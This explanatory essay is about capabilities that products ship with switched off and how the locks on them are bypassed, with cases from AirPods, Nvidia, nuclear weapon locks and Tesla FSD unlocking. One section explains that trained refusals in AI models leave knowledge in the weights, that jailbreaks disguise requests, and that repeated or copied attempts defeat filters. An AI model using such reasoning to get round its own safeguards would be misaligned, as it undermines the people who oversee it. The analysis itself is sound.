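# Capabilities shipped switched off, and how well the locks on them hold

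## What does it mean to ship a capability switched off?

Many products are sold with capabilities that their settings disable. For example, Apple's AirPods Pro earbuds can work as a hearing aid. An owner with mild to moderate hearing loss takes a hearing test on an iPhone, and the earbuds then boost surrounding sounds to suit the result. On 26 October 2026 Apple turned this function on in five Canadian provinces and left it off in the other five, as Ng reported in *AirPods Pro Hearing Aid Finally Arrives in Canada, But Not Everywhere* (2026). The same earbuds are sold in Saskatchewan, where the function works, and in neighbouring Manitoba, where it does not. The function's availability depends on provincial law. Saskatchewan permits over-the-counter hearing aids. Ontario bans the sale of hearing aids without a prescription from a doctor or audiologist, although its government plans to relax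 the ban, according to Jones's *Ontario to allow over-the-counter hearing aids for sale in the province* (2026). Once it does, Apple could turn the function on there without replacing any earbuds.

A **dormant capability** is something a delivered system has the parts and knowledge to do but a lock prevents it from doing. This lock, or **gate**, can be anything that keeps the capability off, such as a setting, a licence check, a filter, a rule of use or, in an AI model, a trained refusal. Many gates are configuration-level safeguards, meaning that someone can change them by editing a setting, a message, a policy or a small part of the software, without rebuilding the system.

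A **bypass** opens a gate without the permission of whoever should control it. For about a year before the October launch, Canadians relied on bypasses, which Ng calls "border-hopping" workarounds. In an **authorised change**, the maker or another entitled party opens, closes or alters a gate, whether or not anyone else hears of it. Apple's launch was an authorised change, and a silent reversal of it would be one too.

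The same terms apply to a car with driver-assistance software that its maker has not enabled in the buyer's country (as with Tesla's region lock), a gun turret that can fire without an operator, and an AI model that could answer a question it refuses.

### Four situations that look alike to a buyer

A product that does not do something looks much the same whatever the reason, and sellers' descriptions rarely make the reason clear. There are four situations to distinguish.

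The capability may simply be absent. Fortune (2024) noted that Apple's cheaper watch, the SE, had never had the blood oxygen feature of the more expensive models. There was therefore nothing in the SE to unlock. Similarly, a language model trained on no Hungarian text has no ability in Hungarian to unlock.

A capability may be present but physically blocked. American rules on hunting migratory game birds forbid a shotgun that can hold more than three shells, unless a one-piece plug fills the extra space. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What hunting methods are illegal?* (2018) requires the plug to be "incapable of removal without disassembling the gun". When manufacturers brought out plugs that a hunter could adjust in the field, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Use of New Shotgun Products May Violate Law, Hunters Warned* (1980) warned that using them broke the law. The rule therefore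 covers how the plug is built as well as how many shells the gun can hold.

Software or a trained refusal may block the capability. In January 2024 Apple disabled blood oxygen sensing on new watches for the American market, after a trade ruling that the feature infringed Masimo's patents. Watches sold abroad kept it, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Sell Series 9 and Ultra 2 Watches Without Blood Oxygen* (2024). A software update in August 2025 restored the feature to watches sold with it disabled, with the readings now shown on the owner's iPhone, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Blood Oxygen Tracker Back in US With Workaround* (2025) describes. The disabled watches had therefore still contained the capability, though press reports often described it as "removed".

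Sometimes only a rule or contract restricts a capability. The regulation that requires the shotgun plug also forbids hunters to shoot migratory birds with a rifle, but no part of the rifle prevents it. Licences for downloadable AI models work the same way when they prohibit certain uses and leave compliance to the person who runs the model.

Real products often combine these. In Ontario, for example, a legal ban backs up Apple's software gate. It is also harder to tell whether a capability is absent or dormant in an AI model, because an inspector cannot open the model and look for a missing sensor. A model that fails to answer may lack the knowledge, may be refusing, or may have been given a badly worded question, and only further testing can show which.

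### Why makers build it in and then turn it off

Companies ship capabilities switched off partly to reduce manufacturing costs. Fitting optional extras on a production line takes time and money. The Irish Times' *Mercedes to charge a subscription for extra performance* (2022) explains that carmakers could save millions by giving every car the same heated seats and headlights and turning them on afterwards. The case is even stronger for software, because a second version needs its own testing and updates.

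A single build also suits a maker that is waiting for approval. The hearing test and hearing aid are regulated features, and Apple offers each one in a country only after it is authorised there, according to Apple's *Hearing Health Feature Availability*. In May 2026 Italy got the hearing aid and India got the hearing test, as Christoffel reported in *Apple Watch and AirPods health features get major new global expansions* (2026). Makers can switch on such features through an over-the-air update, a software change sent remotely after the sale.

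Companies also ship capabilities switched off so that they can charge different customers different prices. Fortune (2025) reported that Volkswagen charges £16.50 a month to unlock about 20 extra horsepower in its ID.3 electric car. According to Auto Express, owners can instead pay £649 once, and that unlock stays with the car when they sell it. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes an earlier example from 1990, when IBM launched a cheaper laser printer that was the same machine as the expensive one, plus a few chips that slowed it down.

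Making a product worse can be profitable even when it costs the seller money, and *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives a condition under which it is. Suppose a customer values the full version at *v* and the restricted version at λ(*v*), and both cost *c* to make. Selling both versions is profitable if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price that the seller would charge for the full version alone. This means the restriction has to hurt the keenest customers most.

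For example, suppose a product costs nothing to produce and has two customers. A business would pay 300 for the full version and 120 for the restricted one. A home user would pay 110 for the full version and 100 for the restricted one.

- Selling only the full version earns at most 300, from the business alone.
- Selling the restricted version at 100 and the full one at 280 earns 380. The business gains 20 from either purchase, so it has no reason to trade down.
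- If each customer valued the restricted version at half the full one, the best pair of prices would earn only 260, and the seller would do better to drop the restricted version.

In the profitable case, nobody loses compared with selling the full version alone, a possibility Deneckere and McAfee raised in *Damaged Goods* (1996). But the profit depends on the lock holding. If the business learns to unlock the restricted version, both customers pay 100 and the seller takes 200, less than it would have earned with no cheap version. Sharp ran this risk when it blocked a DVD player's ability to play European discs by putting a plastic cover over one button on the remote control. McAfee notes that enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover.

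Lawmakers have begun to object to some of these locks. A New York law signed in November 2026 bans subscriptions for a car feature if the hardware was in the car at purchase and the feature then runs without continuing cost or support. Heated seats, the plainest case, fall under the ban. The law exempts driver assistance that depends on software, according to TechSpot's *New York is ending car features locked behind subscriptions* (2026), so carmakers can still charge a monthly fee for the capability that most affects safety.

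Finally, customers may have different permissions. An arms maker can sell the same turret model to armies with different rules on who must approve a shot. An AI developer may give vetted customers answers that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic does with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Who wants the gate open, and who holds the key

| Party | Why it may want the gate open | Who holds the key |
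|---|---|---|
| Owner | To use hardware already paid for, or a function that is legal elsewhere | Usually the maker, through a setting or licence check |
| Outsider | To get help or control that the maker withholds | The maker, if the system runs on its servers; otherwise anyone with a copy |
| Operator under pressure | To act faster than an approval step allows | Often the operator, under a commander's or employer's orders |
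| Maker | To enter a market, sell an upgrade or restore a function after a dispute | The maker |
| Government | To give its own forces or agencies a function that others lack | The maker, unless the contract hands over the controls; the government can permit, forbid or press |

"Key" here means both the right to open the gate and the practical means of doing it. In Ontario the province holds the right and Apple holds the means, so an authorised opening needs both. A gun crew may have the means but not the right, in which case only its discipline under pressure keeps the gate closed.

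### A region check, step by step

A settings check in software is a comparison followed by a choice. The program looks up a stored or measured value, compares it with a list or a number, and runs one set of instructions or another. A toy version for an earbud might read:

```
region = find_region()
if region in approved_regions:
    hearing_aid = ON
else:
    hearing_aid = OFF
```

The amplifying code is already on the device, and these five lines determine only whether it runs. If the true region is Ontario and the approved list contains Alberta, the program should reach the last line and set the function to OFF, but it can go wrong at five points.

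1. **The evidence.** The program cannot observe Ontario directly. It infers a region from signals such as nearby networks or an account's country, and somebody can supply false signals.
2. **The stored region.** If the program saves its finding, somebody may overwrite "Ontario" with "Alberta".
3. **The approved list.** Adding Ontario to the list opens the gate even though the program has located the device correctly.
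4. **The comparison.** An altered copy of the program can skip the question and go straight to ON.
5. **The result.** Somebody can change OFF to ON after the check has run. And if the program never repeats the check, one wrong answer lasts.

The maker can make changes at any of the same points. When Apple adds a new province, it presumably makes something like the third change, and does so legitimately. The program treats legitimate and illegitimate edits the same way unless it also checks who made them.

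Apple's real check is more elaborate than the toy. Heise's *Hack in India* reports that it appears to combine a server's estimate of the country, the region of the user's app store account, satellite positioning, codes from the mobile network, and possibly the time zone and language. In 2024, three hobbyists in India, where the hearing aid function was unavailable, got past the check so that their grandmothers could use the earbuds. They shielded a tablet from outside radio signals and broadcast the names of Californian Wi-Fi networks around it. They also tried to alter the server's answer on its way to the device. As far as heise describes it, they attacked the first point, the evidence, and did not have to rewrite Apple's program. The function stayed usable afterwards, which suggests a weakness at the fifth point as well.

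### When the capability is in an AI model

A large language model has no comparable line of code for each thing it may or may not do. It continues text by converting it into numbers, multiplying and adding them through many layers, and calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The numbers it multiplies by are its **weights**, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a developer runs the model on vast amounts of text while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable. Nobody writes in rules about chemistry or French grammar, so whatever the model can do with either comes from the weights.

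**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It is one way developers create guardrails, which are training or added software that makes a model refuse or divert certain requests. For example, developers might show the model many harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, and adjust its weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. This changes what the model tends to write but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned before, so the knowledge can remain in the same weights that now produce the refusal. Developers can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that flags or blocks certain requests and answers.

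Who controls these gates depends on where the weights are kept. The weights of a **hosted model** stay on the servers of its maker or another provider, and users can only send text to the model and receive text back. The company running it can check that text with classifiers, close an account, or change a guardrail for every user in one afternoon. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an **open-weight model**, and its maker cannot recall the copies. The maker can train the model to refuse some requests and recommend a classifier, but whoever runs a copy decides whether to use the classifier and can fine-tune the model again.

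In terms of the toy program, hosting moves the approved list, the comparison and the result onto a machine the user does not control. The user still writes the request, so the evidence is still exposed to tampering. Someone may disguise a forbidden task as an innocent one, or claim to be entitled to the answer. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in this way is called a **jailbreak**. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can try the same deception, and can also change the weights.

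## What makes one lock stronger than another?

A lock is strong if opening it without permission takes more time, money or skill than anyone who wants it open will put in. Five properties largely determine how much it takes.

- Where the check runs. Users can alter a check on their own device, but not one on the maker's server.
- Whether the attacker holds the product. With the product on a workbench, an attacker can open the case, attach instruments and try for months without anyone noticing.
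- Whether one break opens every unit. A burglar who picks one door still has to pick the next. When a bypass is a file, the second user only has to download it.
- Whether the maker can detect a break and revoke it. A company can close an account on its own server, but it may never hear about a modified device that stays offline.
- Whether opening the lock needs a secret that the product does not contain. If a device compares a typed code with a stored copy, somebody who takes the device apart may find the code.

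Makers can keep the secret out of the product in two main ways. One is to sign each command with a digital signature, a number computed from the command using a private key. The product holds only the matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them, so even someone who reads every chip cannot forge a command. However, an attacker may be able to make the product skip the signature check. The other way is to encrypt something the capability needs. The capability then cannot run until someone supplies the key, so there is no check to skip.

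A trained refusal in an AI model involves no secret of either kind, because the knowledge and the refusal share the same weights.

### Many attempts, or one break that everybody copies

Suppose a filter blocks each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that the filter blocks all *n* attempts is 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100. A filter that blocks 99.9% of attempts lowers the chance of success in 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

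Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either side. Suppose one attacker in 100 happens to hit a filter's blind spot every time, and the other 99 never get through. The filter blocks 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker picked at random has a 1% chance of success whether they try once or 100 times.

Attackers can also learn from failure. Someone who guesses a four-digit code at random, with repeats allowed, has about a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000 guesses, but is certain to find it if they cross off each failed code. A person who rewords a prompt after each refusal also uses failures to choose the next attempt, and may do better than the formula predicts.

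Monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through first. But this works only if the company recognises the attacker when they come back, because twenty new accounts would give them 100 attempts again.

A lock is much weaker if one person's success in breaking it can be copied to other devices. Suppose 1,000 owners each make one attempt on their own device, with a 1% chance of success. If each owner has to break the lock separately, about ten devices open. If any success produces a file that works on every device, the chance that all 1,000 can be opened is above 99.99%. Open-weight models have this weakness, since one person can remove the refusals and post the altered model for everyone.

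### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Graphics cards draw images for computer games, but until 2022 people also used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means earning it by performing repetitive calculations. Miners were buying up scarce cards, so Nvidia built a limiter into its GeForce RTX 3060, launched on 25 February 2021. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver, the software that operates it, looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining rate by about half. Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for miners in the same announcement, so the limiter also helped it sell different products to gamers and miners.

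The check ran on the miners' own hardware, but Nvidia protected it with signatures. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in start-up software.

Nvidia then opened the lock by accident in March, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards ran the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature. A signature shows who produced software, but not whether they meant to release it. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. By then many people had copies, and the driver had no expiry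 date. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, and the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred.

Nvidia could relock only cards that it had not yet shipped. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that from mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required a later driver with the limiter intact. Nvidia did not label these cards differently, so buyers could not tell from the box which version was inside. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that Nvidia was also extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards.

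Outsiders took longer to remove the limit. Some mining programs recovered up to 70% of a limited card's full speed, and others used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit entirely on most cards. When Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the card's mining rate rose from 77 million to about 108 million calculations a second. The software did not unlock two card models with a newer version of the limiter, but later that month NiceHash announced that it could restore 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

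The limiter was still useful to Nvidia for a time, because it only had to last as long as mining was profitable. The full bypass arrived more than fourteen months after the launch. Four months later, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. For most of the time between the launch and the switch, miners with limited cards had to accept lower earnings or find a partial workaround. These dates do not show how many more cards reached gamers because of the limiter.

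In October 2022 Nvidia removed the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes did not mention the change, and described it as a last attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) called that explanation unlikely because mining was no longer profitable. PC Gamer confirmed the removal by testing the new driver, which raised an RTX 3080 Ti's rate from 75 million to over 103 million calculations a second.

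### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons at its allies' air bases, where the people it wanted to stop from using them might already have them. A history of the locks, hosted on Columbia University's website, describes an American inspection of one such base, where a foreign pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

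The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with **permissive action links**, coded locks built into the weapon. Agnew's 1961 memo on a prototype describes a decoder in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach, with a cable running to an accessible socket. A switch in the decoder physically interrupts the arming circuits and completes them only when the correct code arrives. A declassified document published by President and the Bomb describes the links as making weapon-enabling "dependent upon code possession".

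Someone who steals such a weapon can try to guess the code or get around the lock. Early electromechanical locks used four-digit codes, and later ones used six and then twelve digits. Some also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. The number of tries allowed is not public, but if it were ten, a thief would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing a four-digit code and one in 100 billion of guessing a twelve-digit code. This limit works even if nobody is watching, and the thief cannot get more tries by opening a new account.

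The designers worried more about someone getting around the lock. The first devices would have been fairly easy to wire around, so they buried later ones deep inside the weapon. They also designed newer weapons to stop working if anyone tampers with them, until a weapons plant reassembles them. In a 1987 book quoted by Columbia University, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Outsiders cannot test this, because the designs are secret. In 1976 an admiral described the locks to Congress more modestly, as devices to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

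A popular theory is that the code decrypts data the weapon needs to fire. That would be a stronger design than a switch, but Columbia University found no public evidence for it.

A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, checks the code inside the weapon itself. An attacker may have the weapon in hand, and the owner may be unable to see or stop the attempt to unlock it. The lock is strong because the attacker lacks the code and because tampering causes damage. Some models let one code unlock a group of weapons, so a leaked code could presumably unlock the whole group. Custodians limit this risk by changing the codes periodically.

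Strong locks can also stop the people who are supposed to open them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. A lost code or a jammed lock would prevent an authorised detonation. The armed forces resisted the locks for years. In 1974 the defence secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had none, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

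### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

US Minuteman missiles, kept in underground silos, had a related lock in their launch system. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, challenged the official account of this lock. He alleged that the Air Force had set the unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to an ordered launch than about an unauthorised one.

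When Congress asked, the Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that a launch takes two separate processes, enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch, and that the launch control centres do not store the codes.

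Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows a panel in the launch centre with eight code wheels and states that "under normal conditions" crews keep them at 00000000. Although that wording leaves open the use of a different code in wartime, Blair says the launch checklist had no step for entering one. Crews following it turned a switch, which sent whatever code was on the wheels. Blair also recalled that crews had to check that the wheels read all zeros.

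Both sides may be right about different periods. Blair says that in 1977 the Air Force installed new panels, which needed a code that arrived with the launch order. The Air Force's reply matches this later arrangement. Blair quotes a declassified official history that describes the change as "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centre. The Air Force made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews working more shifts, so it planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, and it needed a technical safeguard to make up for having only one officer awake.

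On this evidence Blair's account is more convincing, although it relies on documents he selected and his memory of the procedure. The official history also makes the exact digits less important, because if the code was in the launch centre before 1977, even a random code could not have stopped the crew from enabling the missiles. Today the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, and the crew must also turn in a separate "launch vote".

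### A hardware attack on a Tesla

Tesla uses a secret kept outside the product to protect some of the settings in its cars. A computer in each car stores the settings that determine what the car may do, including its level of driver assistance, its region, its usable battery capacity and whether its rear seats heat up. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on this system by researchers who had the same physical access to the computer as a car's owner.

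Researchers physically attacked the processor that runs a car's screen, which let them run their own software on it and turn on the rear seat heaters without paying. They described the weakness as "not software-patchable by anyone" because it is in the chip itself.

Even with control of the screen's processor, the researchers could change only settings that did not need Tesla's signature. The seat-heater setting was one of these in the software version they tested. Tesla told the team that it had begun requiring a signature for the seat heaters with software release 2022.44. Tesla could not repair the chip in cars already sold, but it could reduce what an attacker gained by breaking it.

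The Tesla attack is also harder to copy than an unlocked Nvidia driver. Yang (2023) noted in *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* that it needs special equipment, custom software and a detailed understanding of how the computer starts. Someone has to work on each car and repeat the attack whenever the computer restarts, although a changed setting survives the restart.

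Werling and colleagues concluded that software locks on hardware features give people more reason to hack their cars. Few owners could carry out the Berlin attack themselves, but they may not need to if someone sells them a finished tool. People already sell devices that unlock Tesla's driving software.

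## How often do drivers unlock assistance features?

Devices sold for Tesla cars unlock Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads while the driver keeps watching and remains responsible. Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not local regulators have approved FSD (Tom's Hardware, *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*). In much of the world, FSD is therefore present but switched off by a region lock. Where it runs, a second lock checks that the driver is paying attention. Drivers have bypassed both locks, but only South Korea has published a usable count, and that count covers only the region lock.

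### How the region lock came open

On 20 March 2026 Michał Gapiński, a Polish software engineer, announced on X that he had Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) running on public roads in Japan and the European Union. TeslaMagz reported that he had done it even on an older Tesla computer, and that Japan had been harder than Europe. Later that month a method for unlocking FSD appeared on GitHub and spread quickly among Chinese Tesla enthusiasts, according to King of Computer Media's *Tesla FSD appears in China to crack the rental industry chain* (2026).

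Buyers soon no longer needed Gapiński's skills. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes small plug-in modules that cost about €500, with users in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* adds Japan and the UK. The modules connect to the car's CAN bus, the network its computers use to exchange messages. Ordinary CAN messages carry no proof of which component sent them, so a computer can't easily reject a false one.

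Reports differ on what the false messages contain. Carscoops describes a device that makes the car appear to be in a country where FSD is allowed. King of Computer Media also reports false satellite coordinates, but quotes an engineer who describes a message that imitates Tesla's authorisation and changes a stored value. In the toy earbud program, faking the location would correspond to corrupting the evidence, and imitating the authorisation to overwriting a saved setting. The devices may not all work the same way. The Seoul police have not explained how the ones they seized work, and outsiders inferred the link to the CAN bus from a police photograph, according to Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer*.

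Buyers only have to plug the device in, whereas the Berlin researchers had to attack a processor by hand in each car. Tesla's software also checks separately for payment, and the devices apparently don't bypass that check. AutoSpies reports that owners still had to pay for FSD before a device would work. Many European owners had already paid.

### What Tesla and the Korean authorities did

Tesla's Korean subsidiary told the transport ministry about the weakness in late March. The ministry then warned that a car with unauthorised FSD no longer meets safety standards, so its owner is not allowed to drive it, as Digital Today reported. Altering software that affects safe operation is punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. Tesla Korea added that its warranty covers only cars in their factory-certified state, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Korea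 and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation* (2026).

In April, Tesla began switching FSD off remotely. Owners saw a message that the car had detected "an unauthorized third-party device" and that Tesla had disabled some functions for safety. Many cars went back to Autopilot, Tesla's basic system for keeping a lane and a distance from the car ahead. According to the message, some features might return after a software update, but Electrek reports that Chinese owners received notices of permanent bans, even if they had paid for FSD. Teslarati reports that Tesla gave no refunds.

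The remote shutdown seems to have worked on most Korean cars. The transport ministry said activation attempts fell sharply in April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. But some attempts continued, and on 23 April the ministry announced it had asked the police to investigate. By late October police in Seoul had referred 80 people to prosecutors without arresting them, and had seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought their device abroad, and one, an IT worker, had built his own from information on GitHub. Tom's Hardware reports that suspects exchanged tips on hiding the activation from the car's logs.

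Other owners tried to avoid detection by keeping the car offline. In June, King of Computer Media described a Chinese business that rented out unlocked Teslas for 100 yuan an hour or 333 yuan a day. The business posted warnings behind the steering wheel not to install updates, use Tesla's fast chargers or connect to Wi-Fi, because Tesla might then find the device and block the car. To keep a feature that Tesla could revoke remotely, the owner had to give up updates and fast charging. The account comes from a single social media post with a photograph, so it is weak evidence of how common such rentals were.

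Tesla may since have restored FSD to some of the owners it had banned. The X account Whole Mars Catalog posted on 28 August 2026 that Tesla was doing so. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) repeated the claim, but BASENOR sells Tesla accessories and had no other source. Tesla had made no statement. Nobody outside the company knows how many owners regained access, or whether Tesla changed its policy, granted a one-time amnesty or made a mistake.

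### How many drivers did it?

The best count comes from South Korea, where a member of parliament released figures showing 85 attempts to activate Tesla's FSD without authorisation by 28 April 2026, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. Only 4,292 of the country's 180,684 registered Teslas could legally use FSD. The recorded attempts equal about 0.05% of the remaining 176,392 locked cars, or one car in 2,100 if each attempt involved a different car.

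Sources disagree on the eligible share. *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'* (Kalmowitz, 2026) puts it at 20%. The Investor's figure is easier to check because it is broken down into 2,708 Model X cars, 1,193 Model S cars and 391 Cybertrucks. Using the 20% share would raise the rate only to about 0.06%.

More seriously, the count covers only detected cases. Owners who hid their logs or stayed offline may be missing, and The Investor notes that privacy law limits the authorities' access to data from individual cars. The count also includes attempts, some of which may have failed. The 80 people the police later identified probably overlap heavily with these 85 cases, since the investigation began with the ministry's tips.

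The rate may be much higher among owners who could have used a device. If a device works only in a car with paid-for FSD, most Korean owners had nothing to unlock. If one in 20 owners of locked cars had bought the package, the 85 attempts would come to about 1% of those buyers. Kim Pil-su, an engineering professor quoted by The Investor, suspects that some drivers were trying to avoid paying. An American-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, which is about equal to the maximum fine, and FSD adds another 8 to 9 million.

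News sites have repeated a far larger number for China, more than 100,000. The earliest traceable version is one sentence in Teslarati's April article, which says that over 100,000 owners in China "reportedly" installed such modifications but does not say who reported it. The number's meaning changed as other sites repeated it. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, a summary of an Autoevolution article, says that Tesla disabled FSD in that many cars worldwide.

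Tesla said in April 2024 that it had more than 1.7 million owners in China, according to Teslarati (2024). The claimed 100,000 would be 5.9% of that number. Tesla has since sold roughly 600,000 cars a year in China, which would bring the total to about 2.9 million by April 2026 and lower the rate to 3.4%.

| Place | Reported unlocking | Teslas | Rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85 attempts by 28 April 2026 | 176,392 locked cars | About 0.05% | Figures released by a member of parliament; undetected cases missing |
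| China | "Over 100,000" owners by April 2026 | 1.7 to 2.9 million | 3% to 6% | One sentence in Teslarati with no named source |
| Europe, Japan, Turkey | No count | Not needed without a count | Unknown | Owners' reports |

If 100,000 Chinese owners had unlocked FSD, their rate would be at least 70 times the Korean one. Some difference is plausible, since Korean owners risked prison and the Korean count misses some who unlocked it. But Gapiński's first post appeared only about three weeks before Teslarati's article, so 100,000 owners would have had to hear of the method, obtain a device and install it in that time. At €500 each, they would have spent €50 million. They would also have needed to own FSD already, and if one Chinese owner in ten had bought it, 100,000 would be between a third and three-fifths of those buyers. Thousands of Chinese owners may well have used the devices, but no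 public evidence supports a particular number, so the 100,000 figure is best treated as a rumour.

### Tesla's case and the owners' complaint

Tesla's main argument is safety. It has not validated FSD for countries where the feature is locked, and an untested system may misread local signs or road layouts. The Seoul police similarly warned that illegally activated FSD could misjudge traffic or react in ways the driver did not intend. Tesla also calls the devices a cybersecurity threat, since hardware that can send commands on a car's internal network might let someone else send them too. Tesla has legal duties as well, and it treated the Korean shutdowns as part of its cybersecurity management system, which UN vehicle rules also require of carmakers.

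The safety argument for locking FSD is weaker in South Korea than in some other places, because whether a driver can legally use it there depends on where Tesla built the car. A trade agreement exempts American-built cars that meet American safety standards from Korean certification, but the Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y are not exempt. A Model S can therefore legally use FSD on a road where a Model Y cannot. The cars differ in other ways, and nobody has certified the Model Y with FSD active, but the lock does not reflect a finding that the software is unsafe on Korean roads.

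In Europe the law changed within weeks of the first unlocks. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, just as Tesla was disabling it in cars with unlocking devices. Germany had not adopted the approval by the end of September, and Schock expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest. An owner could therefore drive from a country where the feature was approved into one where it was not.

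Owners' main complaint is that Tesla charged them for something it could not deliver. Fortune (2025) describes Alexander Kristensen, a Swedish owner who paid the equivalent of $8,000 for FSD in 2021 and could never use it. After he raised the matter with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, the company let European customers transfer the purchase to a new Tesla, which helped only those willing to buy another car. Yicai reported that owners in China who had ordered FSD in 2019 were still waiting in February 2025, when Tesla sent city-driving features only to cars with its newest computer.

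In November 2026 a South Korean consumer group made a formal complaint accusing Tesla of misleading advertising, because most of the cars it sells there cannot use the software, according to Jakobi's *Tesla FSD*. Tesla had already denied responsibility in March and blamed government regulation, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*. Regulation explains why the feature is off, but not why Tesla charged for it before getting approval.

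Enforcement may also have removed functions that owners were allowed to use. In *Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months*, a European owner says the package he paid for included legally available features, such as one that stops the car at red lights and stop signs. He lost them after connecting two devices he describes as diagnostic tools. This is one side of a dispute, and Tesla may have had logs that show something else. But if his account is right, Tesla made the car less capable than it was before he connected the devices.

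Tesla has good reason to turn off FSD where regulators have not approved it, but its other penalties are harder to defend on safety grounds. Electrek quotes emails in which Tesla reserves the right to refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device caused the damage. Refusing to repair an unrelated fault, such as a broken door handle, does not make anyone safer, although the threat may discourage people from buying a device. A permanent ban is also hard to defend, because it would continue after the owner has removed the device and the local regulator has approved FSD.

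### Weights on the steering wheel

The attention check is there because Autopilot and FSD can make mistakes, and a driver who has stopped watching may not correct them in time. Tesla's cars check for attention by measuring the small force of a hand on the steering wheel, and newer cars also use a cabin camera. If the signs of attention stop, the car displays a warning, sounds an alarm and eventually disengages the system.

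A check for hands on the wheel, like a region check, relies on indirect evidence. A sensor in the steering column can measure force but cannot tell a hand from a weight, so people have sold weights to fool it. One was the Autopilot Buddy, which clipped magnetically to the steering wheel and kept the hands-on-wheel warnings from appearing. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered the distributor to stop selling the device to American drivers. The distributor had said it was for use on tracks, but NHTSA did not accept this as an excuse. Later that year the seller brought the product back as a phone mount.

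Tesla has tried to detect these devices with software. *Tesla FSD 已能偵測「欺騙行為」,會懲罰駕駛暫停全自動輔助駕駛系統* (2022) reported that a November 2022 release of FSD could detect some of them. When it detected one, it switched the system off and gave the driver a strike, and repeated strikes led to a suspension. Tesla planned to add other devices as it found them.

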